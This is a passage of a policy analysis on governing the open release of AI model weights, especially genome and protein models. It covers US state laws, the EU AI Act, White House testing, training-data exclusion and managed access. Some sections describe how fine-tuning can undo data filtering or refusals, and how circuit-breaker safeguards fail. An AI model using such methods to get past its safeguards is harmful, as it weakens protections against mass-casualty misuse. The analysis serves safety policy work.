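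Publishing weights counts as deployment under SB 53, because the law's definition includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. Before deploying a model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report that includes the model's intended uses. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, publish and comply with a framework for how they approach these risks. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risk.

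Suppose a company with revenue of $2 billion trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and its own tests suggest that the model could help someone make a weapon capable of killing 1,000 people. The company would not need California's permission to publish the weights, but it would have to disclose its assessment honestly and follow its own framework. If that framework ruled out publishing such a model, publishing it would break the law.

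This is the only part of SB 53 that could hold back a release, and it is weak. The company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, which is 0.05% of this company's revenue. The law could still deter a company that cares about its reputation, because the company would have to publish a summary of the alarming result alongside the model.

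The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing changes with the legislature, and the amendments of March 2026 dropped the prohibition, the only provision that would have made it illegal to publish a model's weights because the model was too dangerous. The final act closely follows California's, with the same 10²⁶ compute threshold, the same $500 million revenue line and the same harm test of more than 50 people or $1 billion. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

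Illinois's SB 315 also combines a compute figure with a test of catastrophic harm.

Most of today's open-weight models fall below the 10²⁶ threshold, so these state rules don't cover them. No released Chinese model has reached it, according to ChinaTalk, and Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b was trained with about a twentieth of that compute. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation. But the finding is about foundation models, so it does not cover narrow models that are dangerous in one field. The state's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but they would take effect only if the Legislature adopted them.

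### The EU's systemic-risk tier

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. ChinaTalk estimates that the largest Chinese training runs exceed the EU threshold but not the American thresholds.

The Act does not define systemic risk by a number of deaths. The risk must come from the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, affect the EU market significantly, and be able to spread widely through the products built on them. Harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole can qualify. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act that the European Commission published in July 2025, makes this more concrete. It names four risks that signatories must always assess:

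- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including making attacks much easier for malicious actors or much more damaging;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, in which a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

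Manipulation is the main difference from California's list, which includes nothing like it.

A developer that wants to publish the weights of a model in this tier cannot use the Act's open-source exemption. It must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Signatories of the Code also decide in advance how much risk they would accept, report their assessment to the AI Office, and agree not to put a model on the market if the risk exceeds that level. Meta, which refused to sign the Code in 2025, still has the legal duties but can meet them in other ways.

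These are the strictest conditions on open release in any of the laws described here. A signatory has promised to hold back a model if it finds an unacceptable risk, though it sets the level of acceptable risk itself. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability or order its withdrawal, but it does not approve models in advance. Its best chance to act on an open model is before publication, when the developer must notify it that the model has crossed the threshold.

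For its security commitments, the Code uses a different baseline from California's and exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But each strong open release can lower the protection that other developers must give their own models, as it could under the rescinded US export rule for closed weights.

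### The White House testing arrangement of August 2026

The United States has no federal law that applies a compute threshold and then a test for catastrophic harm. It has a voluntary testing scheme based on Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), does not mention training compute. It directs agencies to develop a classified method for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

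Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building would be covered. If it would be, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They can also help choose which partners get it early. The aim is to let defenders find and fix weaknesses in important systems first.

The order sets a hazard-based criterion for a single field. A small model built only for hacking could in principle meet its definition, but a biological model could not, however dangerous it was. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. It states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models, and the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and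 Security* (2026), repeats this. The government therefore cannot use the order to stop an open release.

The agencies finished the detailed framework by early August but did not publish it, so what is known about how it treats open models comes from people who attended or heard about the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two terms. It also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* gives the same account of a White House meeting on 4 August.

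The exclusion may not last. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials at that meeting said they were considering adding open-weight models. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached the frontier. On 10 September the framework was still secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the administration nor the companies had to publish the results or name the participants.

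A practical defence of the exclusion is that a scheme relying on goodwill would not reach the Chinese companies that publish most of the leading open models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the scheme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (Qwen is Alibaba's family of models). But the exclusion also leaves out American developers who might have cooperated, and early testing matters more for their open models than for closed ones because nobody can recall an open model after its release.

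Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a conference that any regulatory regime "would be obsolete 48 hours after" the government adopted it. This is a reasonable objection to writing a fixed list of dangerous abilities into law, but a much weaker one to a duty to test models, since officials could update the tests as often as they liked.

Other federal arrangements do cover biology. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes agreements from May 2026 under which five large developers give CAISI early access to their models. CAISI's work includes biological and chemical weapons risks. These agreements are voluntary too, and they depend on a struggling office. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had no permanent leader, had stopped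 publishing its research and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

In September, six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists biosecurity and chemical threats among the areas in which signatories will monitor their models. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). NVIDIA, which helped build Evo 2, signed the accord, but the Arc Institute, which published the model, did not.

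### How a genome model falls through

Consider a genome model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the largest version of Evo 2.

| Rule | Compute figure (FLOP) | The model's compute compared with it | Power to stop an open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, biological models (revoked) | 10²³ | 20 times higher | None |
| US order of 2023, all models (revoked) | 10²⁶ | One-fiftieth | None |
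| EU systemic-risk tier | 10²⁵ | One-fifth | Commission can restrict or withdraw |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | One-fiftieth | Only through the developer's own framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ | One-fiftieth | Only through the developer's own framework |
| White House arrangement of 2026 | None (classified cyber test) | Does not apply | None |

Under the 2023 order, an American developer of this model would have had to report to the government. None of the current rules described here replaces that duty, because each has either a higher compute figure or no interest in biology. The model would have to grow enormously to reach the state thresholds. With the 9.3 trillion letters of DNA used for Evo 2, the rule of thumb for training compute gives the size it would need:

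10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.8 × 10¹² parameters

That is about 45 times as many parameters as the largest Evo 2.

Lowering the state thresholds to 10²⁴ would not be enough either. California's law would still cover only models that their developers designed for "generality of output", and a model that returns only DNA probably would not qualify. The EU tier applies only to general-purpose models, which Evo 2 probably is not. Many of California's duties also apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, which excludes nearly all the universities and non-profits that build biological tools.

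If a genome model gave expert-level help in making a virus that killed more than 50 people, it could arguably meet California's definition of catastrophic risk. But the law doesn't require anyone to apply that definition to a genome model, because the model has already failed the tests of size and generality.

Bringing back the 10²³ FLOP threshold for biological models would close only part of the gap. It would cover the largest Evo 2 and ESM 3 Large but miss the smaller Evo 2 and most other biological tools. It would also apply only to models trained primarily on biological data, so a model trained mostly on scientific papers and partly on genomes could use far more than 10²³ FLOP and still fall outside it.

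The old threshold also gave officials no power over publication. It only gave them advance notice that a large biological model existed, along with the results of any safety tests. That is a modest benefit, but the few developers above the threshold would have to do little more than file a report. Without this notice, the government may first learn of such a model when its weights appear online.

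## Does leaving hazardous data out of training make a model safe to release?

Leaving selected hazardous data out of training makes a model safer to release, but how much safer depends largely on who else can get the missing data. Before publishing Evo 2's weights, the Arc Institute used this method, called data exclusion, to limit what the model could do, although no law required it to.

### Why exclusion appeals for open release

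A chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the dangerous knowledge it learned, so anyone who undoes the refusals can get that knowledge. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra says that developers would ideally build safeguards that resist tampering, but that it is unclear whether they ever will.

Removing a model's refusals does not give it an ability it never learned. Leaving hazardous data out of training also suits protein and genome models, which have no refusal behavior to train, and it requires no monitoring after release.

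Leaving out hazardous data works best when that data is easy to separate from the rest. A developer can remove virus genomes from a DNA collection and leave everything else in place. Hacking ability would be much harder to keep out of a language model, because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

### What Evo 2's developers left out

Evo 2 was trained on about 8.8 trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life. Brixi and colleagues left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) but kept those of phages, which infect bacteria. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) describes the excluded material more broadly, as "pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms", but Brixi and colleagues report removing only viruses.

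Brixi and colleagues then checked whether the exclusion had worked. They measured Evo 2's perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next letter in a sequence, and found that it was high on viruses that infect eukaryotes. They also compared Evo 2's scores with 18 sets of laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins from viruses that infect people. The scores had no correlation with the measurements, although Evo 2 was competitive with leading protein models on bacterial and human proteins. When they tried to get Evo 2 to write proteins from human viruses, its output was essentially random.

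These results are good evidence that the released model lacks the ability, but much weaker evidence about what it could do after others modify it, which matters more for open weights. Brixi and colleagues warned that later changes to the model might circumvent the data exclusion. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that researchers have since partly undone the exclusion, which anyone with the public weights could attempt.

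### What the exclusion cost

The exclusion removed useful abilities along with dangerous ones. The 18 sets of measurements cover influenza, HIV, Zika, dengue and the virus that causes Covid-19, and a model that could predict how these viruses mutate would help vaccine designers. One set concerns adeno-associated virus, which is not known to cause disease and which doctors use to carry gene therapies into cells. The exclusion also covered plant viruses, so Evo 2 is probably of little use against viral crop diseases. Brixi and colleagues sorted viruses by what they infect, a rule that is simple to apply but only roughly separates harmful viruses from harmless ones.

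Leaving out the viruses seems to have weakened Evo 2 only slightly outside virology, since it performed well on most of its other tests. Measuring the effect properly would require training a second Evo 2 with the missing viruses included. That would be expensive, and it would produce the hazardous model that the developers were trying not to make.

ESM3, a protein model from EvolutionaryScale, gives similar evidence. The company kept the largest version closed and released a smaller one trained without viral proteins. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, this exclusion noticeably lowered the open model's scores on virus-related benchmarks. According to the notes for *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the exclusions in the Evo and ESM models left "desirable capabilities intact", which is a fair summary for someone studying cancer genes but not for someone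 working on a flu vaccine.

### Deep Ignorance

The best controlled evidence comes from language models, because small ones are cheap enough to train several times. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained a set of models from scratch on the same amount of text, some with material related to biological threats filtered out and one without any filtering. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens:

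6 × 6,900,000,000 × 550,000,000,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP

This is about one two-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for gpt-oss-120b.

The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for words on a list of suspect terms and passed about 92% of the documents without further checks. A small language model then read the rest and decided which to remove. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stronger version that skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. The second stage used less than 1% as much computation as training the model, so the computation required is not a good reason for a developer to skip filtering.

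The researchers tested the models on a public benchmark of harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46% on it by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the items that other models could answer without seeing the question, and added a harder format in which the model had no list of answers to compare. The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder format, but scored about the same as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

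O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back with further training, as an attacker might. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which developers apply after training to disrupt a model's processing of hazardous topics.

| Challenge | Circuit breaking | Filtered training data |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on unrelated text | Soon stopped working | Held |
| Further training on text related to biological threats | Gave way much sooner | Held for up to 10,000 steps |
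| Relevant text supplied with the question | Held | Failed |
| Further training and supplied text together | Failed | Failed |

A step is one small update to the weights. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps, so 10,000 is a large improvement. But 10,000 steps is still not much training in absolute terms. It used about 300 million tokens, roughly 1/1,800 of the original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who could do this much could cheaply do more. They suspect that good data would be harder to get than computing power. Even the fairly harmless materials behind the benchmark cost more than $200,000 to produce.

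The third row of the table shows a more serious weakness for chatbots. A filtered model can still use a document that someone gives it, and many models can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the information is that easy to find, a person could look it up without the model, so the model adds less. This reply is reasonable for a single fact, but weaker for a model that can read hundreds of papers and combine them.

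Filtering also seems to keep knowledge out of a model but not to prevent unwanted behaviour. Other researchers who filtered toxic text out of training found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with a scientific task and can get them only from a small share of documents, while rudeness or willingness to obey a harmful request needs no special knowledge. If so, filtering guards against misuse but would do little about loss of control.

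These results may not hold for a frontier model. The models in the experiment were weak for their size, answered only short factual questions and could not act as agents. A larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the remaining data, and O'Brien and colleagues leave the effect of scale to future work.

### The filtering of gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss too. According to its model card, the company removed harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, by reusing filters built for GPT-4o. O'Brien and colleagues note that several large developers, including OpenAI, have mentioned filtering, but none has said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

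The filtering apparently left gpt-oss-120b with a good deal of biology ability, since the model still beat human experts on one biology test in OpenAI's worst-case study. Perhaps the filter missed relevant text, or the model filled the gaps by reading and reasoning. The study does not show which explanation is right, because OpenAI did not publish results for an unfiltered version of the same model. A developer that merely says it has filtered its data has therefore given a regulator very little evidence about whether the model is safe to release.

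### Exclusion as a condition of release

A regulator could make exclusion a condition of open release. Developers of a genome model, for example, could publish its weights only if they had trained it without a listed set of hazardous data. This has practical advantages over testing, since nobody would have to generate a dangerous sequence and a small university group could comply by leaving some files out. The condition would also not affect most harmless tools, which have no use for the listed data.

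A regulator could easily check compliance for Evo 2, because its training data are public. Many biology models have unpublished training data, so the regulator would need private access to check them. It would also need a way to catch developers who leave out the listed data but train on something nearly equivalent.

The larger problem is that the condition covers only the model as it is on the day of release. If anyone can download the missing data, a skilled group can try to make up for the exclusion, and the condition mainly stops people who lack the skill or motivation. If only vetted researchers can get the data, exclusion protects much more. The effectiveness of a rule about models therefore depends on who may hold the data. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly argue that adequate control of the most sensitive data would reduce the concern about releasing models openly.

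### Grading biological data by hazard

Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from the data. The levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name. A version of the proposal appeared in *Science* in February 2026 as *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026).

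| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who could use them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything else, which is the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users whose access the provider manages and logs |
| 2 | Worrying traits of viruses that might cause pandemics in animals | Users with an accredited identity |
| 3 | Worrying traits of viruses likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular project |
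| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than natural ones | Users who have passed screening in advance |

This hazard-based criterion applies to data instead of models. Evo 2's developers excluded roughly the data that the first level covers, along with much of the data in the higher levels.

At the top two levels, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send in their code, and only checked results could come out. England's OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers analyse health records without taking copies, works this way. Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop researchers from taking out the raw weights of models trained there on highly hazardous data. Such a model could not be openly released, however small it was, so the decision would depend on the level of the data rather than on size and generality,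 which the AI Act and the American state laws use.

The weak point is computing power, because existing secure environments are mostly used for statistical analysis of patient records. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that large training runs might need special clusters or help from the big cloud companies.

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues say only that more than 100 researchers at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering endorsed data controls. That shows wide support for data controls, but not for the framework's five levels.

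### Objections from open science

Researchers share biological data freely because it speeds up their work, and the Covid-19 pandemic is the hardest case for anyone who wants to restrict that sharing. A University of Virginia post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), praises the proposal but raises the question in its title. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That would help only once officials had recognised the outbreak, but scientists in China posted the first genome of the new virus in January 2020, when only a few dozen cases had been confirmed. The exception also wouldn't help research on related viruses in the years before an outbreak, when much of the preparation takes place.

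Delay is a more everyday worry. In the United States, committees at the National Institutes of Health already decide who may see sensitive human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that approval can take months and that scientists have complained of seemingly arbitrary decisions. Bloomfield's group wants guaranteed deadlines and rules clear enough to leave little room for local judgement.

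Restrictions could also favour rich laboratories, because a secure environment with enough computing for AI is expensive. Researchers in poorer countries may also find it harder to prove their identity to an American data provider. The *Science* article acknowledges this risk, and Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) quotes its call for governments to make sure biosecurity concerns do not exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions or nations. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress pay for a shared platform, which would help American laboratories more than foreign ones.

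Supporters reply that the restrictions would be narrow and similar to the limits scientists already accept on access to patients' records. *Bioinfohazards* estimates that about 1% of biological data would be affected, though that could still include most of the data a virologist uses. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, even proposes managed access as a way to share more data, because American biological data are now scattered across incompatible systems.

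The objections about delay and fairness mostly concern how well governments would run the scheme, and money and good rules could meet many of them. The limits of the scheme's reach are harder to fix. It would govern only newly created data, because existing data can't be recalled, just as published weights can't. Other countries with large biological research programmes would also need to adopt similar rules, since a dataset posted openly in one country is available in all of them. And a state with its own laboratories could produce the data itself. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which summarises a RAND report, warns that such well-resourced groups might be immune to access controls.

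How much the existing public data matters depends on whether models can learn the most dangerous abilities from genetic sequences alone, which is still unknown. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that models also need laboratory measurements of what a virus does. If they are right, much of the data that future models would need does not exist yet, and governments still have time to control it. But they concede that some models already make useful predictions from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revising if this approach works broadly. In that case, much of the important data is already public, and a regulator should assess a model like Evo 2 as though its developers had left no data out.

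## What lies between full release and none for narrow scientific models?

A regulator worried about a genome model has options between allowing and banning its release. Leaving hazardous data out of training limits what the model can do. A regulator can also adjust which models a restriction covers, or let some people have a copy of a model while others can only send it requests. Versions of these last two options already exist, although most have never been law.

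### Four hybrid rules

A hybrid rule uses generality and hazard together. The main designs are these:

| Design | The rule in one sentence | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Generality limit with a carve-out for science | Nobody may publish a model above a set breadth or size unless it does only scientific work. | The exemptions in Aguirre's scheme and MIRI's draft treaty |
| Generality limit plus a domain trigger | Nobody may publish a model without review if it exceeds a general limit, or if it works in biology or chemistry and exceeds a much lower one. | The lower biological threshold in the revoked US order, which only required reports |
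| Hazard test for every model | Nobody may publish a model of any size or field until tests show that it adds little to anyone's ability to cause mass harm. | Amodei's call for tests of all capable models, extended to small ones |
| Tiers that combine both | Breadth and hazard each put a model in a tier, and the higher tier decides who may have the weights. | The proposal by Toh and Jain |

Exempting all narrow scientific models puts no burden on scientists, but it covers hazardous models as well as harmless ones. A legislator could exempt only models that do not design pathogens or toxins, but then someone would have to check models for hazards, which the exemption was meant to avoid.

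A domain trigger's coverage depends on its list of fields and its compute threshold. The 2023 US order applied its lower threshold only to models trained on biological sequence data, so it would have missed a chemistry tool like the drug-discovery model that generated toxic molecules in 2022. Such tools are usually small, so a chemistry trigger with a compute threshold would also miss most of them. A biology trigger with no threshold would cover nearly all of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database.

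Testing every model for hazards is the most consistent design, since it treats open and closed, broad and narrow models alike. Tech Policy Press argued in August 2026 that the US government's risk review should apply to open-weight models, which the White House had apparently left out partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a start-up group. But testing every model takes a lot of people. One expert spending two weeks on each model in Epoch AI's database would need about 2,400 weeks, or 52 years at 46 weeks a year.

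The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that studied open weights in 2024, advised the government to set criteria for which powerful models need testing before their weights become widely available. Testing only those models would reduce the work, but the choice of criteria would matter as much as the test.

A required test can also leave the release decision with the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A well-funded CAISI might keep up with about five frontier laboratories, but it would probably miss many deadlines if it also had to evaluate hundreds of university models.

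Tests might also favour the largest companies. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, warn that scrutiny of open-weight models could protect the leading laboratories from competitors. In biology, compliance could similarly be affordable for drug companies but not for universities.

### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework

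Managed access means giving a model, or some of its functions, only to users who meet stated conditions. The most detailed application of this idea to narrow models is Carter and Butchello's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The framework has four risk levels, and the conditions depend on whether users get the whole model (its code, training data and weights) or only send requests through an API.

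| Risk level | Example | Who may have the whole model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad protein or genome model that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs gene-therapy viruses that evade existing immunity | The same users, if they have a reason to need it | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation |
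| 4, high | Learned from high-risk pathogen genomes and new laboratory data on their variants | The same users, if they have a specific project that requires it | The same users, if they have a reason to need it |

Above level 1, a hosted model has the same conditions as a downloadable model one level lower. The host can watch how people use the model, refuse requests and keep safeguards in place, so it doesn't need to know as much about each user.

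To set a tool's level, a developer starts by assessing its potential for misuse. For this step, Carter and Butchello adapt the Global Risk Index's list of misuse scenarios for eight types of tool. The level can rise if the tool was trained on new experimental data, produces working designs unlike anything in nature, or works across a wide range of organisms. Breadth within biology is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not decide the level alone.

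Evo 2 closely resembles their level 2 example, a broad genome model without laboratory validation. Level 2 would have limited downloads of the weights to identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation, but the Arc Institute published them for everyone. King and colleagues later made working phages, which would count as laboratory validation and might justify a higher level. But the weights were public by then, so a higher rating would have changed little.

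The checks on users also get stricter at higher levels. Level 2 would require an institutional email address or another plausible affiliation. Level 3 adds a video call or an identity document, and evidence that the person belongs to the scientific community, such as publications. At level 4, the developer also checks the project, for example by reading grant documents or contacting a colleague. Carter and Butchello took these checks from companies that make DNA. When an order resembles a pathogen, those companies often go further and may require signed approval from the buyer's biosafety officer.

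A host can look for unusual patterns, such as a very high number of requests, or screen for designs that involve dangerous pathogens. Some experts Carter and Butchello interviewed thought an API with basic identity checks would also make it harder for AI agents to use a tool unsupervised. The protection is unproven, and Carter and Butchello accept that many monitoring methods are underdeveloped.

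Downloads are harder to control. At level 2, the licence would let users share the model only with other legitimate users, and at levels 3 and 4 it would forbid sharing altogether. But a licence cannot retrieve a leaked file. Suppose that each user had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights in a year:

50 users: 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

1,000 users: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The figures are invented, but managed downloads work better for a specialised tool with a few dozen users than for a popular one. For riskier tools, Carter and Butchello suggest letting users work with the weights inside a protected system that prevents downloading.

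Carter and Butchello think that a developer who publishes a model's code and training data can still limit access by withholding the weights, if training takes a prohibitive amount of computing. That might hold for a model of Evo 2's size, but not for the smallest biological models, which take little computing to retrain.

### Who would run it, and what it costs

Carter and Butchello expect several kinds of organisation to run such a system. Large developers could do it, or a research funder could host the tools it pays for and check users partly by whether they belong to its network. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, has committed to a platform of this kind. One contributor suggested that journals should run or support platforms for the tools they publish. The American national laboratories interviewed were confident that they had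 the computers and legal staff to run one, but foreign scientists might not trust a platform run by the US government.

A university group would find this much harder. The group would have to pay for hosting and for lawyers to write a licence, since no standard one exists. It would also need someone to check new users for years after the students who built the model had left. Most journals and many funders also require open data and tools, and several developers had to negotiate with publishers over what they could withhold. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap hosting to developers who follow the framework, and to pay for standard licences and risk-assessment guides. Without that money, a small group might publish its model openly or not build it at all.

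Checks on users can also be unfair. A researcher at a new institute in a poor country may have no recognised email domain and few publications. Several interviewees therefore wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person involved in the decisions instead of relying on automated checks. One interviewee said that some scientists might not want to identify themselves because they feared losing funding or being intimidated over their research interests.

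But the scheme would help some of the same researchers, because a biologist without the hardware or skill to run published weights could still use the model through a well-designed website.

### How developers have divided access

Developers had already divided access to their models in different ways.

| Model | What the public gets | What the developer restricts | Who gets the restricted part |
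|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 (protein structures) | Predictions from a server | The weights | Academic and other non-commercial users |
| ESM3 (protein design) | A smaller open version for academic research, and an API | The weights of the larger model | Nobody outside the company |
| GPT-6 Astra (general) | A hosted model that refuses advanced cyber requests | The most advanced cyber functions | A small group of testers |

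Google DeepMind launched AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 with a server that anyone could use, and let academics download the weights that November. Eligibility for a download depends on whether the user is non-commercial rather than whether the user is safe, so a malicious academic might qualify while a drug company's scientist does not. According to Carter and Butchello, companies often weigh commercial interests together with security and potential misuse in such decisions. Their own framework would probably be more lenient, because AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, much like the framework's level 1 example, which could be released in full to anyone.

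EvolutionaryScale openly released only a smaller version of ESM3 and left viral proteins out of its training data. That omission protects better than a licence that users can break. *Position* (2025) calls for requiring frontier laboratories to release small "analog" versions of their models, arguing that this would serve both safety and innovation. Small size alone would be a poor safeguard in biology, where many tools of concern are already small.

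OpenAI restricted access to Astra by function. It began releasing the model in September 2026, after classifying it as its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI can enforce this restriction because it runs the model, but anyone holding the weights could try to remove the model's refusals. Restricting access by function would be harder for a virus model, because vaccine designers and attackers may want the same function. A host would have to restrict access by user or by pathogen instead.

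Microsoft came closer to a hazard-based rule with the tools from its study of disguised protein designs. The researchers judged that some of the material could help people evade DNA order screening. Microsoft worked with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science to set up tiered access to that material, and *Science* still published the study.

A US national laboratory went further with a detailed model of how epidemics would spread through the American population. Federal agencies describe a scenario, and the laboratory runs the model and briefs them on the results, so no outsider has access to the model. The laboratory told Carter and Butchello that very few journals would publish work based on a model that readers cannot examine.

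### Tiers and trades for general models

Özcan and colleagues propose that a model's openness should depend on how well its developer has shown it to be safe. Most models would stay open. If a frontier model exceeded safety thresholds but had clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could download it. Checks on these researchers would resemble those of UK Biobank, which gives approved researchers access to health data. Other users could work with the model in a sandbox without holding its weights. If no arrangement was safe enough, the developer would not release the model.

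Özcan and colleagues want common standards because companies now reach different decisions about similar models. In 2025, Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure that danger, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison doesn't prove either company wrong.

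Toh and Jain's proposal has three tiers. "AI for Learning" models would have deliberately limited abilities and open weights. Access to "AI for Exploration" models, meant for research and development, would range from open weights to identity checks and monitoring. Nobody could publish the weights of "Full-Scale Frontier AI" models. High training compute could raise a model's tier, but low compute could not lower it, which is important for small biological models. Toh and Jain accept that restricting the top tier would concentrate power and that weights will sometimes leak.

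The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes that leading American laboratories be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule if they claim protection from antitrust law. The laboratories want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the distillation of their models. The open-weight models would first have to pass independent risk evaluations. Gupta and his co-authors want American models to replace Chinese ones, which made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American models.

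They also argue that restrictions can hurt defenders. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards on frontier models blocked its security team's requests for help analysing the attack. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2, running on its own servers. Defenders outside the group testing Astra's cyber functions could have the same problem.

A published model would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe to release and of little use to rivals trying to copy its developer's technology. Gupta and his co-authors think such models exist but concede that the range is narrow. A fixed schedule could put pressure on the evaluators, so the proposal would protect the public only if a model that failed evaluation could be held back past its release date. It would do little about narrow models from universities, which don't need antitrust protection. Carter and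 Butchello's suggestion of free hosting in return for managed access is more useful for universities.

### Two hard cases

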